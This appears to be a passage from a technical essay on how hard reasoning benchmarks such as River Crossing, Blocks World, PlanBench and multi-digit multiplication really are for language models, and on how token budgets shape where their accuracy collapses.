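Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. They kept the Apple prompts with minor changes, varied the boat from two to four seats and the group from 2 to 100 pairs, and ran each combination 10 times. The model had little trouble with two-seat or four-seat boats, however many pairs there were. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, and five pairs were the hardest.

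The table compares some of these puzzles. The number of possible boatloads includes those that break the safety rule, and safe positions that differ only in which side the boat is on count separately.

| Pairs | Seats | Possible boatloads | Safe positions | Shortest solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 5 crossings | little trouble |
| 3 | 2 | 21 | 44 | 11 crossings | little trouble |
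| 4 | 3 | 92 | 92 | 9 crossings | struggled |
| 5 | 3 | 175 | 188 | 11 crossings | struggled most |
| 100 | 4 | 66 million | 7.6 × 10^30 | 197 crossings | little trouble |

The largest puzzle was one of the easy ones, even though it has by far the most people, boatloads, positions and crossings. It is easy because it can be solved in many ways. Once two pairs have crossed and one has come back, any two pairs on the left bank can go next and any pair on the right can return, and the solver only has to repeat these two steps.

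Five pairs is the limit of 2k − 1 for a boat with three seats. Three actors must be on the far bank, without the boat, before any agent leaves. Their three agents must then cross together, a pair must come back, and the three agents now on the starting bank must cross together. A solver that moves agents too early or in the wrong numbers has to undo those crossings.

A tightly constrained puzzle has a smaller search and fewer solutions than one with looser rules. *Pruning the search tree*, a note on the couples version of River Crossing, describes adding constraints as a general way to reduce a search, at the risk of leaving no solution. As with the satisfiability threshold, the hardest puzzles tend to lie between loose and very tight rules, where few solutions remain but a solver still has many choices that look reasonable.

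Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain their results in much the same way and compare five pairs to a phase transition. But they wrongly claim that puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat have a broader solution space, which makes it easier for a model to find a valid path. By their own rule, those puzzles have no solutions. Solutions become plentiful because the boat gets a fourth seat, not because the group gets larger.

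Tightness can't be the whole explanation either. Three pairs in a two-seat boat are also exactly at the limit, and the solution also takes 11 crossings, with the same forced steps in the middle. Gemini had little trouble with it. The five-pair puzzle has about eight times as many possible boatloads and four times as many safe positions, and each position takes longer to check. It is also less famous. The experiment doesn't separate these factors, and 10 runs per puzzle are too few to show small differences.

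In River Crossing with 100 pairs, the model reliably wrote out about 200 crossings, so a long answer is not enough to make it fail. Yet the same model failed on Tower of Hanoi at about 8 disks (255 moves) and above, even when it gave only a few moves at a time. The crossings may be easier to get right because they follow a short cycle and the pairs can go in numerical order, so the model hardly needs to keep track of who is where.

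### Choosing which puzzles to include

Before testing a model on a puzzle, researchers can check that the puzzle has a solution. For River Crossing, this takes little compute. A search that records past positions either reaches the goal or runs out of new positions, in which case the puzzle has no solution. Efimova's analysis implies that with six pairs and a three-seat boat, a group can reach only 17 positions from the start, if people of the same kind are interchangeable. A short program can list all of them, and a model could do the same.

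Impossible puzzles are reasonable to test, as long as "no solution" counts as an answer. The prompt would have to say that some puzzles may be impossible, since asking how a group should cross implies that it can. The test would also need a mix of possible and impossible puzzles, or a model could score well by always answering "no solution". Five pairs and six pairs with a three-seat boat would make a good comparison, because the prompts would differ by a single number but only the five-pair puzzle has a solution.

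Large puzzles can make a model look better than it is. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that models can solve River Crossing puzzles that would challenge even humans. But anyone who has worked out how to get seven pairs across in a four-seat boat can do the same for 100, given enough patience. If the Apple team had used four seats throughout, it might have found nearly perfect accuracy at every size, and readers could have taken that as proof that reasoning scales.

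A better test would keep the number of pairs fixed and change the boat's capacity. With five pairs, going from a three-seat to a four-seat boat keeps the people and the safety rule the same but lets two pairs cross together. It also cuts the shortest solution from 11 crossings to 7 or fewer, so researchers would have to account for length before attributing the whole difference in performance to the looser constraint.

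## Blocks World and the claim that language models cannot plan

Blocks World is the last of the four puzzles in the Apple study. The player moves blocks between stacks to reach a goal arrangement, taking only one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. Researchers have tested planning programs on it since the 1970s, and in the 2020s it became the main evidence for the claim that language models cannot plan.

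In Blocks World, finding some plan that reaches the goal is easy for any number of blocks, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. Researchers can misjudge how hard their test was if they ask models for the shortest plan but accept any plan, or if they compare models on one problem with a program built for the other.

### How researchers describe planning tasks

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers usually describe planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a task into two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can hold, and the actions, including the conditions each action needs and the facts it changes. The task file lists the actual objects, the starting state and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*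 (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a delivery domain with a "drive" action between connected cities. In one task, a truck in Paris has to take a package to London.

A planner is a program that reads the two files and looks for a plan. It has no built-in knowledge of trucks or blocks, so the same planner can work on any domain written in PDDL. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires a shortest one.

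The standard Blocks World domain has four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting one down on the table, lifting one off another block, and stacking one on another block. Moving a block therefore takes two actions. Papers on the puzzle's complexity often count each move as one step, so a 16-step plan in one paper can be an 8-step plan in another.

### Why the shortest plan is hard to find

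Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, studied a version of Blocks World where the table has room for every block. A plan is easy to find without search, because the player can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up, using at most two moves per block.

They also describe a better method, which moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can. When no such move exists, it puts a misplaced block on the table. The resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one.

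Choosing which blocks to put aside makes the shortest plan hard to find. Suppose A sits on C and B sits on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. A can't move into place until B has left, and B can't move into place until A has left, so one of them has to wait on the table. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. With a single deadlock, either block will do, but a large instance can have many overlapping deadlocks, and moving one block may break several of them at once. The shortest plan has m − q + r moves, where m is the number of blocks, q is the number already in their final positions, and r, which is NP-hard to find, is the smallest number of extra moves that breaks every deadlock.

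Without deadlocks, r is zero and the simple method always finds a shortest plan, in time that grows no faster than the cube of the problem's size. Some of these instances have a reputation for being tricky. In Sussman's anomaly, C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. It is famous among planning researchers because achieving one half of the goal first gets in the way of the other half. But it has no deadlock, so the simple method solves it in three moves.

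Difficulty also depends on the goal. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) shows that if the only goal is to get one particular block onto another, an algorithm can find a shortest plan in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

In 1997, Slaney and Thiébaux wrote that "it is not enough to complain that planning problems are hard" and argued that researchers also need to find out why. They repeat the remark on their web page about the puzzle, *Blocks World*. Their paper *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) gives methods for generating random instances and studies which are hard and which are easy. Few tests of language models have examined their instances this way.

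### Three stacks instead of a table

The Apple version has only three stacks, so the player can't spread all the blocks out on a table. Gupta and Nau report that when the table is limited, a plan is still easy to find, though by a different method, and a shortest plan is still NP-hard to find. But they state this for limited tables in general, and the hardness result may not hold when the limit is always three, because fixing the limit can make a problem easier.

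A valid plan is easy to find with three stacks. When the goal is a single stack, as in the Apple study, the player first clears the place where that stack will stand. Then, for each block of the goal stack from the bottom up, the player moves whatever lies on top of it to the other spare stack and puts the block in place. For N blocks, this takes at most about N²/2 moves. Two stacks would not be enough, because the player could only pass blocks back and forth without changing their order.

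Gupta and Nau also show that the shortest plan can be exponentially long if table space is limited and no block may be placed on a smaller one, as in Tower of Hanoi.

The instances that Shojaee and colleagues used are much easier than the worst case. Each size has one fixed pattern. The blocks start in alphabetical order in two equal stacks, with a third stack empty, and must end up on the first stack, alternating between the two original stacks. With four blocks, the stacks AB and CD (listed from bottom to top) become DBCA. If the goal were on the empty third stack, the player could take blocks from the other two in turn and finish in N moves for N blocks. N moves would also be enough on an open table, because these instances have no deadlocks.

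Since the goal is on the first stack, the player has to clear that stack while keeping its blocks in order. One way is to move all but its bottom block onto the second stack, put the bottom block on the third, and move the others on top of it. The player can then take blocks from the second and third stacks in turn. For an even number of blocks, this takes 2N − 1 moves, and no plan is shorter. Every block from the first stack needs two moves to leave and come back, and all but one of them need a third, unless another block makes an extra move instead.

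| Blocks | Shortest plan, open table | Shortest plan, three stacks | Arrangements on three stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 moves | 7 moves | 360 |
| 10 | 10 moves | 19 moves | 240 million |
| 20 | 20 moves | 39 moves | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| 30 | 30 moves | 59 moves | 1.3 × 10^35 |

The number of arrangements grows so fast that blind search soon becomes impractical, but a solver that finds the pattern doesn't need to search. There are never more than six legal moves at any step, and the plans are short. A list of 59 moves takes about 600 tokens.

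DeepSeek-R1 solved the 4-block instance in 44.1% of its attempts, and its accuracy collapsed at 30 blocks. If errors were independent and equally likely on every move, a 44.1% success rate over 7 moves would mean about 89% accuracy per move, compared with 99.3% in Tower of Hanoi. At 89% per move, the model would solve the 30-block instance about once in a thousand attempts. The 4-block result is more informative, because neither solution length nor search size can explain failing more than half the time on a 7-move puzzle. The model probably had trouble working out the moves or keeping track of the stacks.

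The first version of the Apple study asked models for the minimum sequence of moves, although any valid solution counted as correct. In general, finding a valid Blocks World plan is easy, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. Asking for the minimum probably added less difficulty here, because the shortest plans follow a simple pattern. A model that took the request literally may still have spent tokens looking for a shorter plan that would not have scored higher. The revised prompt asks only for a sequence of moves, though the main text still describes the objective as the minimum number. Running both prompts on the same instances would show how much the wording mattered.

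### PlanBench and disguised names

The claim that language models cannot plan is older than the Apple study. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark that tests whether a model can produce plans for tasks described in plain English. In the Blocks World prompts, for example, the model can pick up only one block at a time, and only if its hand is empty. Some prompts also require the quickest plan, with each action taking one minute.

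Early models did badly, and the same group of researchers published several papers arguing that language models can't plan. In their view, models retrieve something that looks like a plan instead of working out what each action does. Kambhampati and colleagues later proposed a more limited role, with models suggesting plans and separate programs checking them.

According to Corrêa and colleagues, the Blocks World instances in PlanBench have at most 5 blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps, or 8 moves. Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements on an open table, and a simple program can search all of them almost instantly. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a small neural network that learned a near-optimal strategy for five blocks by trial and error. The early failures on PlanBench were therefore real, because the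 instances were too small for NP-hardness, search or length to explain them.

PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same states and moves as Blocks World but uses unfamiliar names for the actions and facts. The change of names doesn't affect a planner, which uses them only as labels, but early language models did much worse on the renamed tasks, and some could not solve any of them.

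Replacing the ordinary words in a Blocks World problem with random strings is close to a difficulty-matched comparison, since the search and the solution length stay the same. But random strings usually take more tokens, so the model has more text to read and write. If accuracy falls, the model may have relied on plans it had seen before, or it may have used the meaning of words like "stack" and "clear" to follow the rules, as a person would.

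In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1, an early large reasoning model (LRM) from OpenAI, on PlanBench. Shojaee and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that reasoning models improved significantly on earlier models.

Newer results on the disguised version differ widely between models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested each model three times on 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% and GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. GPT-5.4's score rose to 100% when it instead wrote each problem in PDDL, with several rounds of correction, and passed it to a planner. This suggests GPT-5.4 could understand the disguised rules but had trouble producing a plan from them.

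The scores are not very precise. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference answer, and three rounds of judging the same GPT-5.4 answers gave results up to 6 points apart on this task. A judge that relies on a reference answer may also reject a valid plan that differs from it. Noise in the judging can't explain the 64-point gap between the two models, but checking each plan with a validator would have removed the doubt about the scores.

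### A test against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues used much larger instances and accepted any plan that passed VAL, a standard program that runs a plan to check that it is valid. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Their Blocks World tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans take more than 1,000 steps.

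Each model got one attempt per task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline in such studies, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition.

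GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161, GPT-5 205 and Gemini 3 Pro 233. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most, 245, compared with 234 for the planner Scorpion Maidu. This refutes the general claim that language models cannot plan, at least for satisficing planning. But the models used far more computing power than the planners, which solved many of the tasks within seconds on a single processor core.

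Corrêa and colleagues then replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 solved tasks to 93, and GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231. Newer models depend less on familiar names, but they still solve fewer tasks without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

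Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognized the disguised domains. For example, it identified Sokoban from the structure of the rules alone. It regularly identified Blocks World, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Recognition doesn't seem to have kept its scores up. If it had, the model should have lost more on the four domains it didn't identify, but it lost 7 tasks out of 141 there and a net 7 out of 104 on the four it did.

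### Different domains are hard for planners and models

The table shows how many of each domain's 45 tasks the planners and two of the models solved. In Childsnack, the solver makes sandwiches and serves them to children with allergies. In Floortile, robots paint a pattern on a floor. Miconic is about an elevator, Rovers is about planetary vehicles that collect data, and Transport is about deliveries.

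| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
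| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. It won in four of the eight domains and lost in the other four. Without Childsnack and Spanner, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 181 to 156.

The two models mostly had difficulty with the same domains. When the eight domains are ranked by number of tasks solved, the rank correlation between GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.88. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with the planners is 0.69 for DecStar, 0.29 for Scorpion Maidu and −0.17 for LAMA. Eight domains are too few for precise figures, but a researcher who used LAMA to measure difficulty would have reached different conclusions from one who used DecStar.

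Spanner is the clearest example. A worker collects spanners on the way to a gate and has to tighten the nuts there. The worker can't go back, and each spanner works only once. Many planners guide their search with an estimate that ignores what actions use up, so one spanner seems enough for every nut. They may then explore many plans in which the worker arrives with too few. A language model only has to pick up every spanner and repeat the same few actions. Corrêa and colleagues note that models did especially well in domains with repetitive actions.

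Planners do better than language models on Miconic and Rovers. Worst-case complexity does not explain this gap, since a direct method gives a valid plan in either domain without any search. An elevator can carry one passenger at a time, and the rovers can work through their goals one by one. Even deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many Sokoban tasks (15) as Rovers tasks (16).

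Plan length may be part of the explanation. LAMA's plans ran to 1,438 steps in Miconic and 1,194 in Rovers, and a model has to get every step right. But length can't be the whole reason, because GPT-5 produced a correct Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. Rovers tasks also require a model to keep track of many objects and conditions, such as which vehicle carries which equipment.

Even in Blocks World, the planners' results don't show how hard the tasks are. All three failed on at least 16 of the 45 tasks, although the simple method of first putting every block on the table works for any number of blocks. In the 1990s, programs written only for Blocks World could handle ten thousand blocks in about a second. A general planner isn't given this method. If it lists every possible action before it starts, then with 477 blocks it has to list more than 450,000 ways to stack one block on another or unstack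 it.

According to its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the simple method of moving every block to the table and building the goal from scratch, even when parts of the goal were already in place. This was sensible when any valid plan counted, but it would have scored badly if the test had required the shortest plan.

### Separating names from structure

In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues used smaller instances to measure the effect of names more closely. They replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the action and fact names in 40 Blocks World instances with meaningless tokens, leaving the legal moves and the shortest plans unchanged. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model, solved 67.5% of the instances with the original names, then 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% as the share of replaced names rose. It always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from badly written or illegal actions.

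The overall fall is probably real, but 40 instances are too few to tell neighboring levels apart. The choice of instances may matter even more than the names. In another test in the same paper, also on 40 instances, the same model solved 30% of ordinary Blocks World tasks and 35% of disguised ones. With ordinary names, the difference between the two tests (67.5% versus 30%) is larger than the whole effect of disguising the names.

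Debnath and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the length of the shortest plan without solving the instance. The best predictor was an old planning heuristic that estimates how many steps each goal would take if facts stayed true once they became true, then adds up the estimates. Across three domains, its average rank correlation with the true length was 0.93, compared with 0.66 for the number of objects. Qwen 2.5-72B reached 0.83 after seeing 20 solved examples, so it was fairly good at ranking instances by difficulty, including ones it couldn't solve.

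These figures cover only easy instances. Debnath and colleagues found the shortest plans with a search that stopped after 12 steps or 5,000 states, and they left out every instance it didn't solve. This removed 37% of the Blocks World instances, probably including most of the hardest ones.

Their comparison with the search effort of A* is also less direct than it sounds. They trained a simple statistical model to predict difficulty from features such as the number of objects and goals. On 60 Blocks World instances, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the length of the shortest plan and 0.68 with the number of states that A* examined. These correlations don't show that plan length and search effort go together, because two rankings that each match a third this well can have a correlation with each other anywhere from about −0.08 to 1. The number of blocks had a correlation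 of 0.92 with A*'s search effort on these instances, but only 0.76 with plan length in the full Blocks World set. So adding blocks seems to increase search effort more reliably than plan length.

Names and structure both affect a model's results, so a structural measure alone can't predict which instances the model will solve. Debnath and colleagues used such measures to decide whether to send each instance to Qwen or to a planner. With a cutoff based on structure alone, the best method led to valid plans for 73% of Blocks World instances. This rose to 99% after they adjusted the cutoff using 140 of Qwen's results.

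### Shortest plans for instances without deadlocks

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (April 2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues tested whether a model can find shortest plans in Blocks World. They increased the number of towers, their height and the number of goal blocks, and compared Gemini 3 Pro with LAMA and with an A* planner that guarantees shortest plans. They report that the planners failed as the instances grew, while the model tracked the optimal length with "near-perfect precision".

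They designed the instances so that a formula gives the shortest length. In the main tests, no tower contains more than one of the blocks that the goal mentions. The player clears each of these blocks by moving everything above it to the table, and then stacks them in order. The length of the shortest plan, counted in actions, is

2 × (number of blocks above the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1).

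For example, the simplest instance of their hardest test has 50 blocks, but the goal is only to put one block on another. Seven blocks lie on top of the first and three on top of the second, so the shortest plan takes 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions and doesn't move the other 38 blocks.

A deadlock requires a goal block to start above another goal block, which can't happen if each tower contains only one goal block. These instances therefore lack the feature that makes Blocks World NP-hard, and the simple method Gupta and Nau described would find a shortest plan for each one. The planners failed because they searched without using that method. They also had only 60 seconds per instance, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues.

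The detailed results are weaker than the summary suggests. In the test with one goal block per tower, Gemini 3 Pro found a valid plan for about 58% of instances but a shortest plan for only 21%. In a harder version with two goal blocks per tower, where deadlocks can occur, it again found a valid plan for about 58% but a shortest plan for only 10%. Valid plans in that version were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

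Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the puzzle as an abstract problem about a graph, with no mention of blocks or a table. Gemini 3 Pro still solved large instances, but in the test with one goal block per tower it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. The new version changes the whole description, not just the names, and the model had probably seen few problems like it, so we can't separate the effect of the wording from that of familiarity.

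When Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, whatever the type of instance. We would expect this if it followed a fixed procedure, since a search would use more tokens per step as the number of possibilities grew. Many failures came near the upper end of the range of tokens used. If Gemini 3.1 Pro works at a similar rate, it would reach its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens after about 1,400 steps. The simple method takes up to four actions per block, so Blocks World tasks with more than about 350 blocks could exceed the limit even if the model followed the method without error. Corrêa and colleagues' largest tasks had 477 blocks.

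## Multiplication, sorting and subset sum: known algorithms and token counts

The schoolbook method for long multiplication fixes every step in advance, so a hard search can't explain why a model gets the product of two 3-digit numbers wrong. Sorting a list also has simple methods. Subset sum, which asks for numbers from a list that add up to a given target, looks much harder because it is NP-hard. A 2026 comparison of 12 such problems found that models wrote more when sorting than when solving subset sum, the opposite of what worst-case complexity would suggest.

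### Multiplication as a graph of steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) seeks a better measure of difficulty than size by drawing each task as a graph of elementary steps. Each value is a point, with arrows coming from the values it depends on. In 7 × 49, for example, multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the digit is 3 and the carry is 6. The step that uses 7 × 4 depends on that carry.

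The depth of a graph is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Its width is meant to measure how many values a solver must track at once. Dziri and colleagues also divided the number of values by the depth to get the average number of steps that could run in parallel, and found that accuracy fell as this average rose.

These measures describe a task better than its digit count, but in multiplication they rise together. Multiplying two 3-digit numbers takes 9 one-digit products, while multiplying two 5-digit numbers takes 25, with longer chains of carries and more partial results to add. When accuracy falls on longer numbers, it is therefore unclear whether depth or width caused it. The graph also depends on the method. Dziri and colleagues used the schoolbook method, and another method could have a different depth.

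In tests from the first half of 2023, ChatGPT got 55% of 3-digit by 3-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy was close to perfect on the smallest problems and near zero on the largest, which had 5 digits in each number.

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications of up to 3 digits by 3 and 4 digits by 2. It did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Training on solutions with every step written out gave the same result. Small networks sometimes learn a general method long after their accuracy on the training problems has leveled off. The team therefore spent about $90,000 on extended training, but accuracy on the larger problems did not improve.

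They concluded that the models don't carry out the multiplication procedure but match pieces of a new problem to similar pieces they saw in training. When the models got an answer wrong, the first and last digits were often still right. Those digits can be found without the whole calculation, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The pieces of a calculation also appeared more often in the training data for problems the model solved than for those it missed. When the GPT-3 model trained on worked solutions correctly answered a 4-digit by 2-digit problem, a size it had not seen in training, its working contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time.

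Correct answers that follow mistakes in the working are the strongest of this evidence, because a model that relied on its written steps would rarely reach the right answer after a wrong step. The frequency of the pieces is weaker evidence, because common pieces may also be easy ones. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that models did better on problems with fewer carries, even when the number of digits stayed the same. For example, 40 × 22 has no carries and 99 × 55 has three. A model could therefore do well on a problem like 40 × 22 because it involves less work rather than because the model has seen similar problems.

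Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors compound as a calculation gets longer, as in the formula p^T, and that transformers may therefore have an inherent limit. That argument applies to any solver that makes occasional errors and rarely recovers from them.

### Multiplying with and without written steps

Small models still multiply badly when they have to answer immediately. Bolton and colleagues tested five of them on 16,991 problems and allowed only 10 tokens per answer, too few to write out any working. Google's Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of 2-digit by 2-digit problems, 2.6% of 3-digit by 3-digit ones and 0.8% of 3-digit by 4-digit ones.

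Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The model apparently works out the rough size of the product and some properties of its digits without completing the calculation. The other model families did not show this pattern, so it may be specific to Qwen.

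*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training method can determine whether a network learns to multiply. With ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer transformer got less than 1% of 4-digit by 4-digit problems right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The researchers then trained a transformer of the same two-layer size with worked steps, removing more of the steps in each round until only the question and the answer were left, and it got 100% of the same kind of problems right. The two-layer network's failure under ordinary training therefore did not come from a limit of the architecture.

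Bai and colleagues also examined how the successful network multiplies. Each digit of the product depends on many pairs of digits, plus a carry that can come from distant positions. The network computes the products of these pairs at earlier positions in the text, stores them there and retrieves them when needed. The network with ordinary training learned the outer digits of the product, as Dziri and colleagues' analysis would predict, but never the middle four. Bai and colleagues found a second way to fix this, which was to train the network to predict the running sum for each digit as well as the product.

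Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can have a similar effect. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model first learned from text in which only some of the multiplications, such as 10% or 25%, showed the steps. Its accuracy was about zero after this stage but rose to 100% during reinforcement learning. A test after the first stage would have suggested that the model could not multiply.

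Larger models can multiply long numbers if they write enough. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all of the models were perfect at sorting, and they did very well on addition. Models that did not reason at length did very poorly on multiplication and division. Reasoning models did much better but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 225 one-digit products, so 5,000 tokens would allow about 22 tokens for each. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out hidden tools, so they treat the commercial models' scores as an upper bound.

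The layout of the numbers also matters. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same rule using only their neighbors. Each cell starts with the product of one bit from each number. The learned rule moves these products diagonally into one column and passes the carries along it. The automaton had only 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, but it solved every test problem with numbers of up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits. Transformers trained on the same grid learned to predict a single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it many times.

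Wei's conclusion that multiplication was never as hard as people thought is true of the individual steps, but the grid already contains every one-bit product before the automaton starts. The computation also grows with the problem, from 18 updates for 16-bit numbers to 4,106 updates on a grid of about 34 million cells for 4,096-bit numbers.

| Size | Model and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 digits | GPT-4, early 2023 | 59% |
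| 3 × 3 digits | Qwen3.5-2B, no written steps | 26.5% |
| 3 × 3 digits | Gemma 4 E2B, no written steps | 2.6% |
| 4 × 4 digits | Two-layer transformer, ordinary training | under 1% |
| 4 × 4 digits | Two-layer transformer, worked steps gradually removed | 100% |
| 4,096 × 4,096 bits | Cellular automaton, trained on 2 to 6 bits | 100% |

The number of digits is therefore a weak predictor of whether a system will succeed. Success also depends on how the system learned, how the problem is laid out, and how much computation the system can do before it answers.

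### How much a model can compute per token

A transformer produces its answer one token at a time, passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers for each token. Within a layer, every position can draw on all the earlier positions, so a longer text allows more work in parallel but not more consecutive rounds of work. A network with 50 layers has 50 rounds to compute the next token, whether the numbers in the question have 3 digits or 300.

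Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) summarize what theorists have proved about this limit in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in the class TC0. A logic circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however large the input, if its gates can count how many of their inputs are on. Peng and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a transformer can't solve some problems that have efficient algorithms, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. This result assumes that two complexity classes are different, as most researchers believe.

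Writing intermediate steps removes the limit on consecutive rounds, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, which can start from the previous pass's results. Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that with T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. Roughly, the model can write down the value of one gate at a time. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with problem size, this covers every problem with an efficient algorithm.

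These theorems describe what a transformer with the right parameters could compute, not what it will learn in training. They also don't show that multiplication requires written steps. TC0 circuits can multiply, and Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can express all their tasks. Bai and colleagues' small two-layer network, for example, multiplies while writing only the answer. But a network of fixed size has limited capacity to do this as the numbers get longer, so in practice models write out their steps.

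### Why a fixed budget always produces a collapse

If a model needs written steps and has a limited number of tokens, it will fail at some size even if it reasons perfectly. Suppose a solver needs s(n) steps for a problem of size n, writes c tokens per step and has a budget of B tokens. It can finish only if

c × s(n) ≤ B.

If s(n) keeps growing with n, there is a size beyond which the solver never finishes, as there is for a person with a limited amount of paper.

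The table shows the largest problem a solver could finish if it wrote 10 tokens per step and made no mistakes. The larger budget comes from the Apple study.

| Number of steps | Example | Largest n with 16,000 tokens | Largest n with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Adding two n-digit numbers | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| n log₂ n | Comparisons when sorting n numbers | 207 | 680 |
| n² | One-digit products in long multiplication | 40 | 80 |
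| 2^n | Trying every subset of n numbers | 10 | 12 |

In each case, accuracy would be 100% up to the size shown and 0% beyond it. With 16,000 tokens, this flawless solver would multiply any two 40-digit numbers correctly and fail on every pair of 41-digit numbers. A sudden drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason.

The position of the collapse can be informative, especially if researchers repeat the test with different token budgets, because the distance it moves shows how fast a model's work grows with problem size. Quadrupling the budget quadruples the length of the numbers a solver can add, doubles the length of those it can multiply, and lets a solver that tries every subset handle just two more numbers. If the collapse doesn't move at all, the budget was not the cause. The same is true if a model fails with most of its budget unused, as in Tower of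 Hanoi with 8 disks, where the answer takes up only 4% of the tokens.

The shape of the accuracy curve can also help show why a model fails. A model that makes small, independent errors loses accuracy gradually as the number of steps grows, while a model that runs out of tokens fails abruptly. To see the difference in a puzzle like Tower of Hanoi, researchers have to plot accuracy against the number of steps, not the number of disks.

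In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication of 1- to 10-digit numbers in base 10 and base 7. For every combination of base, operation and length, each model had 32 attempts at each of 50 problems, with at most 10,240 tokens per attempt. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models left 40% of the problems unsolved on average.

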